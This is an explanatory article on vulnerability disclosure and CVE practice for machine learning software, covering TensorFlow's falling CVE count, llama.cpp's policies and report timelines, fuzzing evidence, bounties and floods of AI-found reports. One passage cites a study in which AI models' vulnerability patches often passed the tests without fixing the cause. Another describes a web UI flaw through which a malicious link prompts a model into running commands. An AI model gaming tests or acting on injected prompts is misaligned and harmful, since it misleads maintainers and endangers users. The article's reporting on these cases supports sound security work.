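The limits make sense for model formats that can carry instructions. An attacker who persuades someone to run a malicious TensorFlow model can use its ordinary file operations and doesn't need a buffer overflow. Fixing the overflow would leave the victim almost as exposed, and an advisory might mislead users into thinking that models from strangers are safe after an update. Each advisory also takes maintainers' time, and llama.cpp relies on volunteers to handle reports.

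However, people do load models from strangers. Tokarev and Itach point out that compressed versions of new open models appear within days of a release and that people want to run them locally for privacy, cost and control. Sandboxing every model is good advice, but a policy can't rely on these users following it.

The comparison with programs is also wrong for GGUF, which holds only data. A user who opens a GGUF file has not agreed to run anything, so a parser bug gives the attacker a power that the format was not supposed to allow. llama.cpp's section on untrusted models repeats much of PyTorch's wording, even though PyTorch's older format, unlike GGUF, can carry instructions. A better rule would count memory corruption in any parser for a data-only format as a vulnerability and keep the exclusion for formats that can carry code.

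A project's policy determines only what that project calls a vulnerability. Another organisation may still assign a CVE, as VulnCheck did for Tokarev and Itach's ten findings after the two failed to complete the process with llama.cpp's maintainers. Operators should also assess how the bugs a policy excludes affect their own services, because a crash that TensorFlow dismisses may be a serious problem for an operator whose customers can upload models.

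### Why TensorFlow's CVE count collapsed

| Year | CVEs according to stack.watch | Advisories in TensorFlow's register |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 35 | 34 |
| 2021 | 201 | 200 |
| 2022 | 164 | 170 |
| 2023 | 22 | 20 |
| 2024 | 1 | None listed |
| 2025 | 2 | None listed |

The official register shows the same rise and most of the same fall. Small differences are normal because the register numbers advisories by its own year, while the tracker uses the date a CVE became public. The register is undated, so the lack of later entries is weak evidence by itself.

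The single CVE from 2024 describes an older bug. According to Safety CLI, a company that tracks vulnerable packages, TensorFlow had already fixed it in version 2.13.0, but the CVE databases didn't publish it until July 2024. Of the two CVEs from 2025, one concerns TensorFlow Serving, a separate server program, and the other concerns a wrong result, where a compiled model gave random outputs.

Counts for 2026 are less reliable. Stack.watch lists no vulnerabilities, but *TensorFlow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* lists one from February that lets a local user gain extra privileges. Counting database entries instead would overstate the total, because several can describe the same older vulnerability. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-550* (2026), for example, is one of three entries with 2026 numbers for the same CVE from 2023.

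Three explanations for the fall are possible: TensorFlow ran out of bugs, people searched less, or its maintainers stopped counting most crashes.

Repairs must have removed many of TensorFlow's easy bugs, but Qin and colleagues' harnesses still found 21 crashes in it in 2025.

Less searching is a more plausible explanation, because a few teams produced most of the advisories. In the register, 176 of the 200 entries for 2021 credit security teams at the Chinese technology companies Qihoo 360 or Baidu. In 2022, 42 of the 170 credit researchers at Brown University, where Christou and colleagues built IvySyn. If two or three of these teams moved on to other software, the count would fall sharply even if TensorFlow stayed the same.

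But people did keep reporting crashes. huntr, a site that pays for bug reports, shows how two of these compared with earlier reports about the same functions:

| Function | Advisory in 2021 | Report on huntr in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a tensor | Crash from negative sizes | Null pointer crash, closed as "informative" |
| Three-dimensional max pooling | Crash from a zero or negative size | Crash from too large a size, closed as "informative" |

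Other crash reports from 2024 were marked as spam. Similar crashes received advisories three years earlier, which is good evidence that the standard changed. It isn't conclusive, because the sample is small, some reports may have been poor, and neither version of TensorFlow's policy has a date that would show whether the change came before the fall.

A changed policy is the best-supported explanation for the fall in TensorFlow CVEs, and it probably also led people to search less for bugs. Huntr now lists a reward of $0 for TensorFlow bugs of every severity. The fall is therefore poor evidence that TensorFlow became safer.

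There is no sign that attackers have used these bugs. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* counts 432 CVEs, none of which appear in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It also counts 260 with public exploit code, but for a TensorFlow crash that code may be just a few lines of Python that reproduce the failure. The catalogue includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported, so there may have been others. Still, the lack of known attacks suggests that most of these bugs were unattractive to attackers. Attackers did exploit a flaw in MONAI Label that a stranger could reach.

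### What 3,049 repairs have in common

Projects also record their bugs differently, which CVE counts don't show. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched the code changes of five projects for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "validate". Two of the researchers then read and labelled the results.

| Project | Vulnerabilities by the study's count | Official CVEs |
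|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 35 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |

The total is 3,049, but most of these are better described as repairs that may matter for security. The study did not establish whether an outsider could reach each fault, so its numbers help show which mistakes programmers make but are not a count of exploitable bugs.

The most common mistake, at 9.65%, was failing to check an algorithm's parameters, such as a filter size. Next came missing checks on a tensor's number of dimensions (8.34%) and size (5.90%), followed by memory leaks (5.48%), accesses outside a buffer (5.10%) and integer overflow (4.55%). Missing checks on parameters or tensors caused about 97% of the faults specific to deep learning. This supports fuzzing with inputs that break one sensible rule at a time.

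Lai and colleagues consider these bugs harder to find and repair than ordinary ones. Many repairs described the symptom but not the cause, and few came with steps to reproduce the failure. In one OpenCV case, the first patch added a check that slowed the program and could produce wrong results, so the developers had to rewrite it after studying the outside library involved.

These difficulties are real, but the study doesn't compare them with those in ordinary software, where developers also write vague patches and misunderstand libraries. It reports that repairs were spread fairly evenly from under 10 changed lines to more than 1,000. The number of changed lines is a rough measure of difficulty, because one change may include tests or unrelated work, and a one-line repair can take days to find.

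The paper also describes TensorFlow's vulnerabilities as growing exponentially, from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023. But the register shows that 34 is the count for a single year, while 243 is the running total since 2018. The yearly count fell in 2022.

### Judging a fuzzing campaign

Luck affects which bugs a fuzzer finds, so a comparison needs repeated trials. Suppose two fuzzers are equally good and no runs tie. If each runs three times, the three best results will all come from the same fuzzer by chance one time in 10. With five runs each, the chance that the five best results all come from the same fuzzer is

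$$\frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{1}{126}.$$

The fuzzers also need equal time on the same hardware, with the same sanitizers. That time should include preparation, because another fuzzer could test more inputs during the 23 hours that VistaFuzz spends reading documentation.

Testing on known bugs shows whether the fuzzing setup works at all. The tester removes an old fix, such as one of llama.cpp's size checks, and runs the fuzzer for the planned time. If the fuzzer misses the restored bug, the harness may not reach that code or the oracle may not detect the failure. Finding the bug is weaker evidence, because new bugs may be quite different, and it is weaker still if the fuzzer's developers chose their inputs after studying the same old bugs.

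Continuous fuzzing with a service such as OSS-Fuzz gives the fuzzer more time and tests new code as developers write it, but even after years it can miss bugs and leave code untested. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes bugs that remained in Exiv2, an image metadata library, after the project joined OSS-Fuzz in 2021. It also describes a library that OSS-Fuzz did not cover at all, although two common document viewers install it by default. The two-decade-old bug that Google found with a harness written by a language model was in OpenSSL, one of the most closely examined encryption libraries.

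A fuzzing session that finds no failures is weak evidence that an attacker can't cause one. At 500 runs a second, a fuzzer tries 43.2 million inputs in a day. If the inputs were independent and none failed, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 14.4 million inputs from that generator trigger a failure. But the session would have only about a 1% chance of getting past a 32-bit checksum even once, while an attacker who calculates the correct checksum gets past it on the first attempt.

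A maintainer who reports a clean result should state how long the fuzzer ran, which functions it reached, which sanitizers and other checks were on, and whether it found a previously fixed bug that was put back into the code. Without these details, "No crashes in 24 hours" could describe a thorough test or one in which the harness rejected every file.

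## Reporting the bug and getting a CVE

Once a tester has shown that an outsider can exploit a failure, the maintainers need to fix it before attackers learn about it. Testers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report the vulnerability privately to the maintainers and publish the details later.

### The usual order

1. Find the right contact. Most projects explain how to report in a file called SECURITY.md. RAPIDS, a set of machine learning libraries from NVIDIA, offers an online form, an encrypted email address and GitHub's private reporting. llm-d, an inference project, has a private mailing list. If the faulty code comes from another project, that project should get the report.
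2. Report privately, with the smallest input that causes the failure. The report should give the version, the settings, the cause and who can trigger the bug. RAPIDS also likes to know whether the reporter wants to write the repair. Crashes with the same cause belong in one report.
3. Agree a publication date. llama.cpp asks for at least 90 days.
4. Test the fix on the original input and on similar ones. This matters more now that language models write many repairs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two leading models patch six serious vulnerabilities and found that few patches fully worked. The models often closed only some of the routes to a bug, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause.
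5. Request a CVE from the proper CNA. A CNA can reserve the number early, so that the fix and the advisory can both refer to it.
6. Publish the affected versions, the first fixed version and any workaround. A working exploit can wait until users have had time to update.

Some projects want certain bugs reported publicly, so a reporter should read the project's scope before choosing a channel. *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious link send a message to the model in the user's name. If the user had enabled tools and let them run without confirmation, the message could lead to commands running on the machine. Corona still reported it as a public issue, because llama.cpp's instructions ask for this when a bug is in the web interface.

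### What a CVE record contains and who can assign one

A CVE record is short. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) reproduces one for a minor llama.cpp bug:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Assigner | VulDB |
| Dates | Reserved 2 August 2026, published 3 August |
| Product | llama.cpp, from ggml-org |
| Description | A failed assertion in the template parser, which needs local access to trigger |
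| Severity | 4.8 |

Records also normally name the type of weakness and link to references, such as the bug report or the repair.

Each CNA assigns CVE numbers within a set scope. Companies usually cover their own products, and GitHub covers projects that publish advisories on its site. OSV's entry for the GGUF overflow of July 2025, for example, lists GitHub as the assigner. Security companies such as VulnCheck and VulDB also assign numbers to bugs in other people's software. A bug should be reported first to the CNA whose scope fits it most closely, and MITRE is a CNA of last resort.

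A CNA can assign a CVE number without reproducing the bug or getting the maintainers' agreement. In the record above, VulDB says the project had received an issue report but had not responded. A CVE therefore shows that a CNA accepted a claim, which is weaker evidence than a maintainer's confirmation.

### The Maryland reports of 2016

Stevens and colleagues disclosed five vulnerabilities and obtained three CVEs, all for bugs that they said allowed code execution or crashes. They received none for the bugs that only changed predictions or clusters, including the Malheur fault that could overwrite other people's data. Stevens and colleagues write that many of these bugs were labelled WONTFIX, meaning the maintainers declined to fix them. They conclude that people misunderstood the threat from machine learning bugs.

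There is little evidence for this conclusion. Only four of their seven bugs lacked a CVE. Malheur's maintainer fixed one of those, and the researchers looked for harm from another, the rounding in Malheur, and found none. The other two are the rendering fault in OpenCV and the lost digits in scikit-learn, so "many" means at most three bugs and possibly only two. Stevens and colleagues' slides instead apply "many" to the five disclosed vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which maintainers had fixed two of the five and OpenCV's maintainers had promised to address the other three. The paper also doesn't report whether anyone requested CVEs for the four bugs without them.

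The slides quote one reply that security was "not among our top priorities". The reply was to a report of code execution, so the reluctance wasn't limited to bugs that change predictions.

The Malheur fault is the best support for their complaint. It deserved a CVE because it let one person's file alter another person's data in memory, which is a loss of integrity even if the attacker can't run code.

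### Who repairs a flaw in a dependency

Stevens and colleagues leave open who is responsible for some of the bugs. They ask whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive, and whether OpenCV should give up speed to handle invalid input that developers failed to filter.

It is fairly clear that libarchive's maintainers should fix the flaw in libarchive, because one fix helps every program that uses the library. Malheur's maintainer then has to ship the fixed version and correct any fault in Malheur itself. CVE numbers are likewise assigned once for a flaw in a shared library, not once for each program that uses it. Under llama.cpp's policy, reports about third-party code in its `vendor` folder also go to the projects that wrote it.

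The division doesn't work when a program contains its own copy of the code, as with the apps that copied llama.cpp's old Android example. No rule requires anyone to find those apps, but a reporter can search for the most widely used copies and tell their developers before publishing.

The OpenCV question is harder. An image decoder reads files, often from strangers, so it should check them itself, even though this makes it slightly slower. Leaving the check to the caller can be reasonable for an internal operator, but only if the documentation makes this clear. Otherwise the library's developers and the application's developers may each assume the others have done it.

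### CVEs for wrong answers since 2016

Version 4 of the CVE Program's rules, which took effect in August 2024, defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition makes no special case for AI software. A wrong answer can harm integrity, so it can qualify as a vulnerability even without a crash or code execution. But the rules also discourage CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) from assigning CVE IDs to behaviour with no security impact, and most wrong answers have none.

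stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow* describes CVE-2025-55556, in which TensorFlow 2.18.0 gave random results after compiling an embedding, a layer that turns items such as words into lists of numbers. The description mentions neither an attacker nor a decision that the random results would change, so on this description it was an ordinary bug that didn't need a CVE. It still has a severity of 6.5. The site classes its weakness as "Embedded Malicious Code", a category for harmful code that someone has hidden in a product, probably because a person or a program matched the word "embedding".

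CVE-2026-7141 has a much better claim to a CVE than the TensorFlow bug because it crosses a boundary between users, since one vLLM customer's request could change another customer's answer. However, its cause is disputed and may be harmless rounding.

So the 2016 pattern has only partly changed. Bugs that produce wrong answers can now get CVEs, but most CVEs still go to crashes, as they did among TransFuzz's findings.

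A reporter with a wrong-answer bug can improve the odds of getting a CVE by stating who could exploit the bug and whom it would harm. For example, "Anyone who can upload a file can make the scanner pass another user's malware" describes a vulnerability and gives the maintainer a claim to test, whereas "The function returns 0.3 instead of 0.7" describes only a bug.

### How llama.cpp handled reports

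Tokarev and Itach give a timeline for the ten llama.cpp CVEs they published in August 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | They report an overflow in the code that prepares batches |
| 20 October 2025 | They contact MITRE about CVEs for several bugs |
| 5 January 2026 | llama.cpp closes the overflow report without a fix |
| 7 January 2026 | They report the Android bugs, and llama.cpp closes the reports that day |
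| About April 2026 | They report the use-after-free bug in the web server |
| About May 2026 | llama.cpp closes that report without a fix |
| 7 May 2026 | VulnCheck reserves ten CVE numbers |
| 7 August 2026 | They publish |

MITRE issued request numbers but never assigned a CVE, despite months of follow-up. Nearly 13 months passed between the first report and publication, more than four times the 90 days that llama.cpp asks for.

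The reporters' account doesn't give the maintainers' reasons for closing the reports on the overflow and the server. The Android decision is easier to understand, because llama.cpp had replaced that code three weeks earlier. The maintainers may have considered the server bug only a crash, since Tokarev and Itach had not achieved code execution there.

In their policy, the maintainers describe themselves as volunteers who work on a "reasonable-effort basis" and invite other contributors to help review private reports. They require a working proof of concept and reject reports written entirely by AI. An earlier version of llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* allowed AI-generated reports if the reporter disclosed the use of AI and reviewed the report first.

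ngxson narrowed the policy on 11 January 2026, six days after llama.cpp closed the overflow report. In the discussion of a second change that day, ngxson explained that the developers intended some server features only for a person's own machine and didn't want people to report faults in them as vulnerabilities. That is a sensible way to save time, as long as the software makes those features hard to expose by accident. One participant suggested making the server reachable only from the same machine by default.

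ngxson also named one report that the policy would still cover. Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026) describes the bug, CVE-2026-21869, in which the server failed to reject a negative number in a request and then wrote outside its memory. There was no fix when the CVE came out. Being in scope therefore didn't guarantee a repair before publication.

*Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025) reports, however, that the maintainers had stopped creating advisories for the RPC server until they had more confidence in its security. Rohlf's fuzzer for the server immediately found several bugs that an attacker could use only to crash it. Separate advisories for each would not have helped anyone, and Rohlf instead submitted fixes as ordinary public code changes. This is often the best route when a project already warns people not to expose a component.

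That route depends on somebody reading the public reports. According to the record for CVE-2026-78147, another RPC flaw, GitHub's issue tracker closed the report automatically because of inactivity, which doesn't necessarily mean anyone had judged it to be wrong. VulDB assigned the number, and the record appeared on 23 August. A project that directs some security bugs to its public tracker should exempt them from automatic closure, though it may suit old feature requests.

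The project still maintains the RPC server, however. vuln.today's *Llama Cpp* lists a CVE from 29 October, with a patch, for a bug that let a stranger stop the server with one badly sized message.

Reporters have caused problems too. 135266653 (2026), in *Security Advisory*, posted six flaws in GGUF parsers to a public mailing list on 15 May, the day they were discovered. The timeline doesn't mention any contact with llama.cpp, whose policy covers the code and asks for private reports. None of the six had a CVE number, and the advisory marked only one as a candidate. It rated that one critical, but the overflow it describes occurs on 32-bit systems. Some of the others are described only as risks or theoretical memory sizes. At least one looks easy to fix, since the C++ parser limits a tensor to four dimensions and the Python parser has no limit. The details were already public, and the maintainers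 would have to check all six flaws to learn which mattered.

### When a maintainer is silent or refuses

When maintainers don't reply, the message has often reached the wrong person or got lost among other messages. The reporter should try a second contact, repeat the planned publication date and ask whether the maintainers need help. If this fails, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can try to reach them.

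If the maintainers refuse, they may be right, so the reporter should ask why and compare the reason with the project's policy. If the bug only lets programmers crash their own programs, a public bug report with a suggested fix is enough.

If the bug does put users at risk, the reporter can ask a CNA outside the project for a CVE, as Tokarev and Itach did. The request should include the maintainers' objection so that the CNA can judge both sides. After the agreed date, the reporter can publish the cause, the affected versions and a way to stay safe. Tokarev and Itach published their patches, which gave operators something to act on. They also published a detailed account of exploiting two bugs, one of them unfixed, though operators needed much less detail to protect themselves.

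### Missing and doubtful CVEs

A missing CVE matters because most vulnerability scanners depend on CVE numbers. They compare the software versions on a machine with databases that take much of their information from CVE records. For example, OSV generated its entry for the July 2025 overflow from the CVE Program's files. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631 llama.cpp* (2026) shows that an import program opened a tracking entry for one of the server bugs on 6 August. A scanner that relies on CVEs would not have warned anyone about the six parser flaws posted in May.

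A CVE helps only if its range of affected versions is correct. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-43632* ends that range at b9060 for one of the server bugs, so a scanner could report a later build as safe when it is still vulnerable. Scanners may also fail to detect llama.cpp when it is built into another program.

A doubtful CVE takes up the time of everyone who uses the software. If 1,000 organisations each spend half an hour on the disputed vLLM record, they spend 500 hours in total, probably far more than it would take to determine the cause. The wrong category for CVE-2025-55556 could also lead someone to deal with a numerical bug before real attacks.

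Even an undisputed score can mislead, because the severity rating can change with the version of CVSS. CVE-2026-78147 scores 6.9 ("medium") under CVSS 4.0 and 7.3 ("high") under CVSS 3.1. If a company promises to fix every high-severity flaw within a week, whether that deadline applies could depend on which version its scanner shows. The US National Vulnerability Database marks the record "Deferred", which means its staff aren't prioritising an analysis of their own.

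Anyone who finds a mistake in a CVE record can ask the CNA that assigned the number for a correction. The CNA can change the text, mark the record as disputed or reject the number.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. Several sources have offered bounties for machine learning software, but their coverage is uneven. huntr pays $0 for TensorFlow bugs, which gives people little reason to look for them. llama.cpp's policy doesn't mention payment.

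The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, buys bug reports about other companies' software and handles the disclosure. It sets a fixed deadline, which helps when maintainers are slow. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026) lists a llama.cpp flaw that one of Trend's own researchers reported on 22 May, with a deadline of 19 September, 120 days later.

Payment also attracts people who submit reports without checking them. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes changes to the bounty programme of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It also says that a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation is preparing policy templates and advice on recognising junk reports. A language model can write a convincing report in a minute, while a maintainer may need an hour to find that it is wrong. Paying only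 for confirmed bugs doesn't remove this imbalance, because sending a false report still takes almost no effort.

For machine learning libraries, paying for repairs and working harnesses would probably be better. Both are easier to check and remain useful after the first bug is fixed.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

The largest public count of AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software with its strongest models. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public figures:

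| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 217 fixed flaws in the November ledger and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of those 5,083 reports had therefore led to a recorded fix. Poireault compares the fixes with all 37,966 findings and gives a share of less than 0.5%. The correct figure is 0.57%, and the comparison is also unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

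The true number of fixes is probably higher than 217. VulnCheck has counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic and notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Many maintainers may also still have been within a normal 90-day period, since the ledger gained 4,613 entries in the 55 days between the two counts.

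Even so, reading 4,866 reports at half an hour each would take maintainers 2,433 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, before anyone wrote a fix. Anthropic has the same problem. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The new service scans projects for free if their maintainers sign up, but it leaves more of the checking to them. Poireault writes that Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for all their reports at once.

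curl's experience shows what that checking can involve. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were undecided. He had therefore rejected 76% of the 25 cases he had decided, while Anthropic gives its true-positive rate as 94.2%. The two figures may measure different things, since a report can describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability. curl is also only one project, and people have searched it for bugs for years. For a maintainer, though, a real bug with no security impact still takes up time meant for urgent reports.

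The volume of reports is also weakening the case for keeping them secret. *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*, a summary of an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes several people finding the same flaw before the planned publication date. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,650 in the same 55 days. VulnCheck takes this to mean that others are finding and fixing the flaws first, though the count could also include repeats among Anthropic's own findings. If attackers can find a flaw with the same tools, a long delay before publication mainly benefits the attackers.

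In a discussion about shortening the period of secrecy, Greg (2026) argued that publishing bugs immediately doesn't reduce the work or speed up repairs, and that it adds interruptions because people have to stop what they are doing to respond to a public flaw. A reasonable compromise seems to be a shorter disclosure deadline for bugs that are easy to find and a longer one for bugs that are hard to find and slow to fix.

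Refusing all AI-written reports is no longer practical for many projects. Schwartz (2026), in the mailing-list message *Re*, quotes a summary of a decision by the security team of GNOME, a Linux desktop. The team will stop forwarding reports to projects that ban AI-generated content, because most reports now contain some. A project with such a ban could miss a serious flaw.

A team that fuzzes a machine learning library can avoid overloading its maintainers by asking how many reports they can handle, sending the most serious ones first and attaching a tested fix to each. If the team has found 40 missing checks of the same kind, one patch that adds a shared checking function will help the maintainers more than 40 CVE requests would.
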